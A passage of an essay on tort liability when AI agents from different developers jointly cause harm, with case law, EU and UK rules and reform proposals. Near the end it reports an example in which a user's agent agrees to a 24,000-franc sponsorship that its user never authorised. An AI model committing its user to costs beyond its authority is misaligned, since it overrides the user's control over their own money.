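These agents shared one goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user, with the users competing for a shared resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the study compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents, each serving a different researcher, shared a computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could exchange messages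 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent as teams grew from 4 agents to 16.

In another setting, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to get a patient seen in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing knowledge was usually not the obstacle. Separate agents did not always do worse than a single agent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams running on GPT-5.6-terra did about as well as the single agent (89.6 against 89.9 percent), and with better instructions the Claude teams overtook it.

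Neither experiment tests responsibility between companies. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents had one developer and one task, and Paliskara and colleagues separated their agents by user, not by developer. No firm stood to lose money or had a reason to hide a fault. Rival firms are unlikely to accept the remedy of a lead agent with authority over both their products, but a marketplace could impose a rule on everyone. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings and food orders with Opus 5, 45.5 percent succeeded without any change and 73.1 percent when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. That rule would not have saved the "confirmed" order, because both agents had read the message.

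## How tort law treats harm with more than one cause

A court that hears a claim over the "confirmed" order has to decide who pays the $12,000, even if nobody can settle who is to blame. The rules come from tort law, which covers wrongful harm even between parties who have no contract. To keep contracts out of the example, suppose the spoiled goods belonged to a grower who had left them with the seller and never dealt with either developer. Suppose also that the court finds both developers careless because neither built an agent that would ask what "confirmed" meant.

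To win a negligence claim, the grower must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused harm. Causation has two parts, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated separately in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). The carelessness must be a factual cause of the harm, and the harm must be among the foreseeable risks of that carelessness. In a product defect claim, the grower must instead show that a defect in the manufacture, design or warnings of the defendant's product caused the harm. Most American states do not require proof of carelessness for this claim, though their tests for bad designs and missing warnings often come close to requiring it. Both claims require causation, and courts apply different rules to different patterns of causes.

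### When each cause was necessary

On 27 July 1922, a locomotive hit a petrol truck at a crossing in Arizona and killed the driver, Bill White. According to the State Bar of Arizona, White's employers had let him drive exhausted in a truck with faulty brakes, and the railroad had failed to clear its right of way or give adequate warning of the train. He might well have lived if either had taken more care. The court refused to hold the employers and the railroad liable together because the negligence of each was "separate, distinct, and independent" of the other's.

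American tort law does not currently require the causes to be connected. The best guide is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law that is not binding but that courts often adopt. Section 26 makes the but-for test the ordinary standard for factual causes. A comment adds that the other causes of the harm may be innocent or wrongful, known or unknown, and may be unrelated to the defendant.

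*Doull* illustrates the rule. A nurse practitioner had failed to diagnose blood clots in the lungs of a patient, Laura Doull, who later died of complications. Doull's family argued that, because there were several possible causes, the judge should have asked the jury only whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed, reasoning that a jury can apply the but-for test to each alleged cause in turn and that a defendant does not have to be the only cause. The jury had found the nurse practitioner and her supervisor negligent but decided that their negligence made no difference. An expert for the defence had testified that the disease was already well established by the time of the missed diagnosis.

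The court traced some of the confusion in this area to the mistaken belief that a harm can have only one but-for cause. Firm A's defence relies on the same belief and would fail under section 26. A true joint failure will usually fall under section 26, because both agents pass the but-for test.

### When each cause was enough

The truck case, in which two agents each tell the haulier to switch off the cooling, resembles an old problem about fires. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (1927), a fire started by sparks from a locomotive merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the but-for test fails.

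The court made the railway pay for the whole loss, because if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the victim would bear the loss. The railway might have escaped liability if the other fire had a natural origin, such as lightning, or was so large that it engulfed the railway's fire. But the railway had to prove one of these, and it hadn't tried. In a similar case in 1898, the same state's court had found a railway not liable because nobody could identify the source of the other fire.

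Section 27 of the Restatement now treats each of two sufficient causes as a factual cause, and the NESS test gives the same result. The law professor Sebok explains in *Damages* that section 27 leaves the division of the loss to a later section, under which each of two wrongdoers is liable for all or part of the damages. So if both developers in the truck case were careless, neither could escape liability by showing that the other's instruction would have spoiled the goods anyway.

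The Massachusetts court adopted section 27 for simultaneous sufficient causes in *Doull* but called such cases exceedingly rare. The state's model jury instructions, *Premises Liability* (2024), therefore put them in a supplement, separate from the ordinary instruction for several causes.

### When only one party did it

On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Tice and Simonson. A bird flew up between them, and both men fired towards Summers from 75 yards away. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages. The pellet that caused it came from one of the two men's guns, but nobody could tell which.

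On the ordinary burden of proof, Summers would have lost against both men, since neither was more likely than not to have fired the pellet that injured him. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden because both men had been negligent towards Summers. Each was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The American Law Institute's *§ 28. Burden of Proof* keeps this rule but limits it. The claimant must sue everyone who might have caused the harm, and must prove that each of them wrongfully exposed the claimant to a risk of harm and that at least one of them caused it. It must also be unreasonable to expect the claimant to prove which one did.

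*Summers* does not fit the "confirmed" case, even if the two developers blame each other. Both agents contributed to the loss in that case, while one of the hunters in *Summers* had not injured Summers's eye at all. Discussions of shared causation often confuse these situations. Even the *Summers* opinion quotes the rule for two sufficient forces, although only one pellet hit the eye. The same court distinguished the two in a 1997 asbestos case, *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois*. A footnote excerpted in Alexi's *What is the burden shifting instruction in alternative causation cases?* separates harm to which every defendant contributed from harm that one defendant caused and at least one other definitely did not.

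A small change to the truck case would bring it under *Summers*. Suppose both agents carelessly send the instruction to switch off the cooling, but a network fault loses one of the messages, and the truck records only that it received an instruction. Both firms put the goods at risk, but only one firm's agent spoiled them. A log that identified the sender would clear the other firm, whereas in the "confirmed" case even a perfect log would clear neither.

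Relying on *Summers* would make the grower's claim harder than it needs to be. The grower would have to sue every party that might have caused the harm, and the parties would argue over which firm's agent caused it, when both did. Under section 26, the grower could sue Firm B alone and would not need the burden of proof to shift.

### When nobody can identify the manufacturer

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic oestrogen sold to prevent miscarriages, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour, blamed the drug, and sued eleven of the about 200 companies that had made it. All of the companies had used the same formula, and so much time had passed that nobody could find out which one had made her mother's pills.

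In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority held that *Summers* did not apply as it stood, because the company that made the pills might not be among the defendants, whereas both hunters in *Summers* had been in court. The majority also rejected the argument that the companies had acted in concert, since copying a competitor's tests and marketing is common in industry. It refused to hold every company liable for following the same safety standard, partly because the government had played a large role in setting that standard.

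The court instead created a rule known as market share liability. The claimant has to sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. A company with 20 percent of the market would pay 20 percent of each award, so over many cases its payments should roughly match the harm its own pills did.

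Justice Richardson dissented, objecting that a company could have to pay for an injury it very probably had nothing to do with. Courts elsewhere have mostly been unwilling to follow the majority, according to *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, which plainly welcomes the trend. The rule might one day suit a case where one of many interchangeable shopping agents caused harm and disappeared. It has no role in the "confirmed" case, where the agents' developers are known.

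### When science cannot tell which exposure did the harm

Arthur Fairchild inhaled asbestos dust while working for more than one employer and died in 1996 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Medical experts could not tell which exposure had started the disease. His widow therefore could not prove that he would have stayed healthy but for any particular defendant's negligence, and the Court of Appeal dismissed her claim.

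In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this. It was enough that a defendant had wrongfully and materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham, one of the judges, noted that otherwise an employer could avoid all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people who had already inhaled too much asbestos elsewhere.

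The judges in *Fairchild* meant the exception to be narrow, and they left the earlier decision in *Wilsher* (1988) standing. In that case, a premature baby went blind after a doctor negligently allowed it too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was responsible. Lord Hoffmann later explained that the cases differ because the exception applies only if the competing causes would have done the harm in the same way.

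*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed, and the House of Lords took up that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks for one employer in 1958, for about six months for another in 1962, and for several short periods when he was self-employed. The first employer was insolvent and had no known insurer. The lower courts had ordered the second, by then called Corus, to pay for the entire loss, less 20 percent for Barker's failure to protect himself.

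The House of Lords reduced Corus's liability to its share of the total risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that Corus was liable for creating a risk, since nobody had proved that it caused the disease. Unlike a disease, a risk can be split between employers, just as people can hold different numbers of tickets in a raffle. Families could therefore lose much of their compensation if some employers were insolvent. In one of the other appeals decided with Barker's, insolvent companies accounted for 83.22 percent of the exposure period, so the solvent employers would have owed only about a sixth of the damages.

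Parliament then made each responsible employer liable for the whole loss again in mesothelioma cases, through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. Proportionate shares can still apply in other cases, and an English court used them for lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks*.

Agents built on language models could create similar uncertainty. Suppose several firms' agents send careless messages to a purchasing agent, which then places a ruinous order. Any of the messages could have prompted the order, and rerunning the exchange doesn't reveal which one did. The claimant would want to rely on *Fairchild*, but Lord Bingham limited his reasoning to cases that met six conditions, all about employers and asbestos. In the "confirmed" case there is no such uncertainty, so there is no reason to divide the loss according to risk.

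### How much each party owes

When several parties are liable, the amount each owes depends first on whether the harm is indivisible, meaning that it cannot be split into parts caused by different parties. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann quotes an example from a 1961 judgment in which four men, acting separately, strike a victim one after another. If each man inflicts a distinct wound, he pays only for that wound. But if the shock of the whole attack costs the victim a month's wages, that loss is indivisible and each man is liable for all of it. Similarly, if Firm A's agent had ruined the grower's strawberries and Firm B's agent the lettuces, the loss could be divided. But the mismatch over "confirmed" spoiled a single shipment, so that loss is indivisible.

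Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, though not more than once. In *Barker*, Lord Scott gives the example of a pedestrian hurt in a collision between two negligent drivers. The pedestrian can claim the whole loss from either driver, however the drivers divide it between themselves. A driver who pays more than a fair share can recover the excess from the other in a claim for contribution. Statutes govern these claims in most American states, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a guide by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, last updated in June 2026. Under several liability, by contrast, each party owes the victim only its own share.

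The shares usually come from comparative fault, a system in which the judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Any percentage assigned to the victim reduces the award. By Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's count, ten states generally follow the "pure" version, in which even a victim who was mostly to blame recovers something. In most other states, a victim with too large a share of the fault gets nothing.

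These percentages measure how badly each party behaved. When a jury assigns them, it supplies the kind of norm that was needed to divide the $12,000 with the Shapley value, though the jury may never state that norm. The majority in *Sindell* accepted that juries cannot set the percentages precisely.

### A $12,000 award with one insolvent firm

Suppose the court awards the grower $12,000 and assigns 70 percent of the fault to Firm A and 30 percent to Firm B. If both firms can pay, Firm A ends up paying $8,400 and Firm B $3,600 under either several liability or joint and several liability. Under joint and several liability, the grower might collect all $12,000 from Firm B, but Firm B could then recover $8,400 from Firm A.

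The choice of regime matters when a firm can't pay. Suppose Firm A is insolvent and pays nothing. The American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on apportionment lists five regimes for indivisible harm, because American states differ so much that no single rule describes them:

| Regime | Firm B pays | Grower's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $12,000 | $0 |
| Several liability | $3,600 | $8,400 |
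| Joint and several liability with reallocation | $12,000 | $0 |
| Hybrid with a fault threshold of 50 percent | $3,600 | $8,400 |
| Hybrid with a fault threshold of 25 percent | $12,000 | $0 |
| Hybrid by type of damages | $12,000 | $0 |

In a threshold hybrid, a party is liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches the threshold. The table shows two thresholds because Firm B's 30 percent share falls between them. A hybrid based on type of damages typically applies joint and several liability to financial losses, such as spoiled goods, and several liability to pain and suffering.

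If Firm B were insolvent instead, Firm A would bear the $3,600 shortfall in every row except several liability, where the grower would bear it.

Reallocation spreads an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. It doesn't change the figures in the table because the grower did nothing wrong. But suppose the grower had mislabelled the crates and bears 10 percent of the fault, with 60 percent for Firm A and 30 percent for Firm B. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the grower bears $1,200 of the loss and Firm B pays $10,800. With reallocation, Firm B and the grower split Firm A's unpaid $7,200 three to one, so Firm B pays $9,000 and the grower bears $3,000.

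Joint and several liability was once the rule throughout the United States. ATRA (2025), an association that campaigns to replace it with several liability, counts forty states that have modified it. The law firm Kennedys counts fifteen jurisdictions that keep it in pure form. These total more than the number of states, so the two organizations must define modification differently. According to another law firm, White and Williams, Florida uses several liability for negligence and product claims but keeps joint and several liability for intentional wrongs and for economic damage from pollution. Georgia has no right of contribution, which is consistent with its use of several liability, since no defendant there has to pay more than its own share.

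### Whether the solvent firm should pay for both

The main complaint against joint and several liability is that it is unfair to marginal contributors, since a defendant with 1 percent of the fault can have to pay the whole award if the others have no money. ATRA argues that a party with 20 percent of the responsibility should pay no more than 20 percent of the award. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann observed that a defendant who is liable for the whole loss becomes a guarantor for any other wrongdoer who is insolvent or can't be found. He cited American asbestos litigation, in which liability has spread to companies that played a very small part but still have money or insurance. A large developer whose agents trade with those of hundreds of start-ups could be in a similar position.

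Either Firm B or the grower has to bear the $8,400 that Firm A can't pay. Even if it is unfair for Firm B to pay more than its 30 percent, it is surely more unfair for the grower, who was not at fault, to bear 70 percent of the loss. Kennedys gives the same justification for the law, that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is worse than overburdening a defendant who was slightly at fault.

The complaint also tends to rest on equating 30 percent of the fault with 30 percent of the damage. If Firm B's agent had read "confirmed" differently, none of the goods would have spoiled. Lord Hoffmann accepted joint and several liability for defendants who actually caused the harm, because another party's contribution is no reason to reduce what they owe. He thought it unfair only when there was a small chance that the defendant had caused the harm. His objection therefore applies to the asbestos cases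 but not to a true joint failure, in which both firms were certainly causes. Under *Doull*, a court can also excuse a defendant whose contribution was truly trivial.

Joint and several liability also shifts the work of tracing the other parties to someone better able to do it. Firm B may be able to identify Firm A from its log of the transaction, whereas the grower has only the rotten fruit as evidence. Joint and several liability with a right of contribution seems the better rule for victims like the grower, who had no part in choosing the agents.

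The case is weaker when the victim is a business that chose the other party. A seller that deals with an uninsured start-up's agent to get a better price has accepted some risk that the start-up can't pay for its mistakes, and it is not obvious why Firm B should bear that risk instead. Reallocation would help only if a court treated the seller's choice as a fault, and seeking a good price usually isn't one.

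Threshold rules are a compromise, but they can make a large sum depend on a difference in fault too small for any jury to measure. With a threshold of 25 percent and an insolvent Firm A, Firm B would owe $2,880 if the jury put its fault at 24 percent, but $12,000 at 26 percent.

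## Applying tort law to agents from different developers

The example so far has assumed that both developers were careless. A real grower would have to prove it, and the claim is most likely to fail at that step. The grower can show who owned the goods and that both agents caused the loss, but may be unable to show that either developer did anything wrong.

### Whose loss counts

A court first considers what kind of loss the claimant suffered. Many tort rules exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The grower's goods rotted, which is property damage. A buyer that lost the profit on reselling them has only a financial loss and would normally have to rely on its contracts. Most losses from trading between agents will probably be purely financial, like the buyer's. If an agent overpays or misses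 a delivery, a tort claim may fail before the court considers which agent was at fault.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is stricter still about whose loss counts. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. It treats software as a product, even if customers reach it only through the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write them into national law. An older agent can also come under them if an update, or the agent's own continued learning, changes it substantially. But the directive compensates only natural persons, which means human beings and not companies, and only for some kinds of damage:

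| Claimant | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A farming company | Spoiled strawberries | No, the claimant is not a human being |
| A self-employed grower | Strawberries grown only for sale | No, the property was purely for business |
| A private collector selling wine from her own cellar | Wine that overheats on the loading dock | Yes, if an agent was defective |
| A private buyer | The profit she hoped to make on resale | No, the loss is purely financial |
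| Someone who eats the spoiled strawberries | Illness | Yes, if an agent was defective |

The grower therefore gets nothing from the directive, and the wine collector will have to stand in for the grower wherever it matters below.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers unintended harm and does not bind courts. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, strict product liability in the UK is unlikely to cover pure software, so an English grower would have to prove negligence. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes contract as the primary basis for allocating liability. That works for the buyer and the seller,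 but the grower has no contract with either developer.

### Why fault is harder to prove than causation

The grower can prove causation by showing that the goods would have survived if either agent had interpreted "confirmed" differently. Proving fault is harder, because the grower must show that a firm should have built its agent differently. Firm B's agent would have saved this shipment if it had used Firm A's interpretation, but it would have failed with other buyers.

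Both agents also behaved as designed, which matters because product law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, in which an item departs from its design, from a design defect, in which the design itself is unsafe. If an agent ships on "confirmed" because its developer meant it to, it has no manufacturing defect, so the grower has to show that the design is unsafe. The grower would have an easier case if the agent had shipped at random. Developers of predictable agents may therefore be harder to sue, even though predictable agents are better for nearly everyone.

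*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Ordinary consumers have no expectations about how two programs should interpret a status message, so the grower would need the risk-utility test. The obvious alternative design is an agent that asks what "confirmed" means before it ships.

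One test of whether a careful developer would have built that agent is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which treats a party as careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Firm B believed that half of purchasing agents used the other reading, so its expected loss was $6,000 per order. Asking which reading applied would have cost almost nothing, so Firm B was careless by this formula.

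But the 50 percent figure was only an assumption in the example. If only one order in 100,000 involved a mismatch, the expected loss would be 12 cents, and a question that delayed every shipment of fresh fruit could easily cost more. The grower therefore needs evidence of how often agents interpret the word differently. Hardly anyone has such evidence yet, and the best of it may be in the two firms' complaint files.

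Under the directive, the collector doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is safety rather than fitness for use, Firm B could argue that a misread order is only a commercial disappointment. This argument is weak when the misreading ruins property, which the test is meant to protect. Firm B has a better argument: a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the collector could not win just by showing that a rival's agent asks questions.

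### Whether developers must design for other firms' agents

The grower's best reply is that the duty to expect strangers should apply in law. A court should judge Firm B's agent by how well it copes with the counterparts it will foreseeably meet, so it's no defence that the agent works well with a copy of itself.

The directive supports this reply, because it requires a court assessing a product's safety to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with it, including connected ones. Its example is a smart home, where one household usually chooses all the devices. Firm B could object that nobody "used" the two agents together, because a buyer and a seller each choose one agent and want opposite things from the deal. But a sales agent is useless without buyers, and once some of those buyers are agents, only a very narrow reading would exclude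 them.

Firm B may also argue that it could not have foreseen Firm A's rule. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a reply to this kind of excuse, which is that an AI system's failures to do what people want are foreseeable as a class even when the specific failure isn't. The same is true of misunderstandings between agents. Yao accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. In the "confirmed" case, it would make both firms look careless but wouldn't show which was worse.

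The duty weakens with distance from the harm. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK statement concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. If Firm B built its agent on a rented model, the model's developer would probably not be liable for such harms. Firm B itself is more likely to be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer's liability becomes more likely as its system can do more without human input.

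Precautions can also cause harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that cars that brake automatically for hazards outside their lane may also brake for phantom threats and get hit from behind. Similarly, an agent that stops at every ambiguous word may leave fruit rotting in a warehouse. A court would have to count the deals that extra caution ruins as well as those it saves.

How long the duty lasts varies by jurisdiction. Florida judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, which suits products that don't change after sale, such as ladders. Under the directive, a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and the manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If Firm B learns in March that many buyers' agents use the other reading and has done nothing by June, it may be liable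 even if it shows that its agent was safe when first released.

Under the directive, a firm can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the firm itself knew. The standard therefore avoids the problem with Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, which favoured a firm that had not investigated other firms' agents.

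### Proof when an agent is unpredictable

In the "confirmed" case, causation is easy to prove once the grower has proved fault. It is harder if the agents behave inconsistently, because a rerun may not show what would have happened with a better design.

English law might adapt. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) quotes the UK statement's suggestion that courts might approach causation differently if an AI system's "black box" nature makes it impossible to prove what would otherwise have happened. Deka Chambers also sees no reason why the principle of material contribution should not apply to AI. Under that principle, if several wrongdoers together caused the damage, a claimant can succeed against one whose negligence materially contributed to it, without proving that the damage would not have happened but for that negligence. This would help a grower whose loss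 followed from careless messages by several firms' agents, but the grower would still have to prove fault.

The directive has a more detailed procedure, which would go like this for the collector:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose.
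3. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

A court should also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. These rules would help claimants a great deal when a single opaque agent fails, but less in a joint failure. The duty to disclose applies to the defendant, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the collector sues only Firm B, she may not get Firm A's half of the record. And the presumptions are meant for claimants who can't prove technical facts, but in the "confirmed" case, everyone may know exactly what both agents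 did and still disagree about whether it was safe enough.

### How a jury divided fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was badly hurt.

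McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom also dismissed a manufacturing defect claim, so the plaintiffs had to challenge the design and the warnings. They argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane.

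In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes roughly $43 million. Several liability, Florida's general rule, would produce that share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

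Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July 2026.

The jury split fault between a driver and a manufacturer, so the case is only a loose guide to a dispute between two developers. Jurors know how a careful driver behaves but not how a careful purchasing agent does, so the percentages of fault they assigned to Firms A and B would depend heavily on expert witnesses.

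The treatment of McGee is more instructive because the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, who was not a defendant. If the grower sued only Firm B in a state with similar rules, Firm B could argue that Firm A was mostly at fault. The grower would then have to defend Firm A's design, probably without Firm A's records.

The case also shows why claimants need rules on disclosure. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain data about the crash. Electrek reports that an outside researcher then retrieved the data, and the judge sanctioned the company. Under the directive, the court would presume a defect if the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence.

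### Blaming the AI and blaming the other firm

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. If an AI system allegedly harmed a plaintiff, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

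AB 316 would do little to help the grower. It stops a firm from arguing that its AI agent acted on its own, but neither firm needs that defense, because both agents did what their developers intended. In a joint failure, each firm would much rather blame the other, and the statute leaves room for that. It expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity, so Firm B may still argue that it could not have foreseen Firm A's rule and that Firm A was more at fault.

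Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the statute doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The natural reading is that each company loses it for any system it developed, modified or used. It is less clear whether Firm B could argue that Firm A's agent acted autonomously, since Firm B did not build that agent and arguably did not use it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help Firm B little, because Firm B's own agent was also a cause of the loss.

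The directive limits how far Firm B can blame Firm A. If both agents were defective, the two firms are jointly and severally liable to the collector. If only Firm B's agent was defective, Firm A's conduct doesn't reduce what Firm B owes her. Firm B can pursue Firm A afterwards if Firm A is also liable, but Firm B's terms of sale can't limit the collector's claim. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that, in England, a 1978 statute on contribution may allow a defendant to recover part of its payout from a developer.

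### Agents that choose one another

Suppose the seller's agent delegates the truck booking to a freight agent built by Firm C, which it found in an online directory. It doesn't mention that the goods are perishable, and the freight agent books a truck with no cooling. Nobody at Firm B or the seller has ever heard of Firm C.

Under the American component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when another firm builds it into an unsafe product, unless the supplier substantially participated in the integration. This rule makes sense when the other firm chose the parts and could have tested the result. Srinivasan points out that agents select each other while they run. A court would have to decide whether Firm B had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. If so, Firm B would be responsible for a combination it had no chance to test. Otherwise, there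 may be no assembler, and each developer can say that its own part was sound.

The directive is clearer and mostly favours Firm B. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it connects to its product or authorises someone else to connect. But it does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. So Firm B would not be liable for Firm C's defects just because its agent supports an open protocol such as A2A. It might be liable if it presented a set of approved freight agents as part of its own product.

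Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. A firm that delegates to an AI agent resembles an employer, but the doctrine requires an employee who has committed a wrong. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, an account of the draft UK statement, notes that an AI system has no legal personality, so in law it can't commit a wrong. The doctrine also requires a principal who authorised the work. Srinivasan argues that this requirement isn't met when agents delegate across companies, because a deployer may not know which agents acted for it.

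According to Deka Chambers, the final UK statement compares an autonomous AI system to a human child. This seems more promising than comparing it to an employee. English law can hold an adult liable for careless supervision of a child, but it doesn't make parents pay for every wrong their children commit. The freight case would then depend on whether Firm B or the seller took reasonable care in deciding what the agent could delegate and what it had to pass on. A rule that every freight booking must state the required temperature would probably have been enough.

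*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which an orchestrator coordinates teams of agents under engineered constraints. Whoever runs the orchestrator could plausibly count as an assembler or supervisor, but no one holds that position when two agents interact in an open market.

### Proposals for new rules

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law is enough. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". The law professor Gabriel Weil replied that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and there might be nobody who is liable under current law. The grower's difficulties support Weil's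 doubt in a more ordinary setting. Bessent's approach depends on victims winning their cases, and a victim who can't prove fault or a defect will lose.

Some members of Congress want to change the standard. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which might remove the step at which the grower's claim is most likely to fail. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The grower is a third party, but Firm B's agent shipped the goods as its developer intended, so the grower would need "unintended" to cover a deliberate action with an unwanted result. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable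 limits on their models' hacking skills, so it would not apply to a spoiled shipment.

Liability without fault would help the grower get paid, but it would make the dispute between the developers harder to resolve. If both firms are liable despite taking reasonable care, a jury may have no bad behaviour to compare, and the court would need some other basis for dividing the $12,000.

Srinivasan wants legislators to choose a basis in advance. One of her options is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. In the freight case, the presumption would fall on Firm B, whose agent chose the freight agent and left out the crucial fact. It would not settle the "confirmed" case, because neither agent was directing the other.

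Yao would start from the relationship between the agent and its user. If the user controls each step, ordinary product law applies. If the two plan together, courts can borrow from the law on contractors and professional advice. If the agent drifts from the task, courts can borrow from strict product liability and the rules for employees who leave their work to pursue their own business. A court would use the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

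In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to seek access but not to agree to a sponsorship, so it is easy to find where the agent departed from his instructions.

The "confirmed" order involved no such departure, because each agent stayed within its own user's instructions. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires an agent to check constraints and confirm important steps as it works. If that means confirming with the user, it would not have saved the goods, because the buyer would have approved a hold, the seller would have approved a sale, and the truck would have left on time. The standard would have to require each agent to check with the other as well.

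## How liability rules change what developers do

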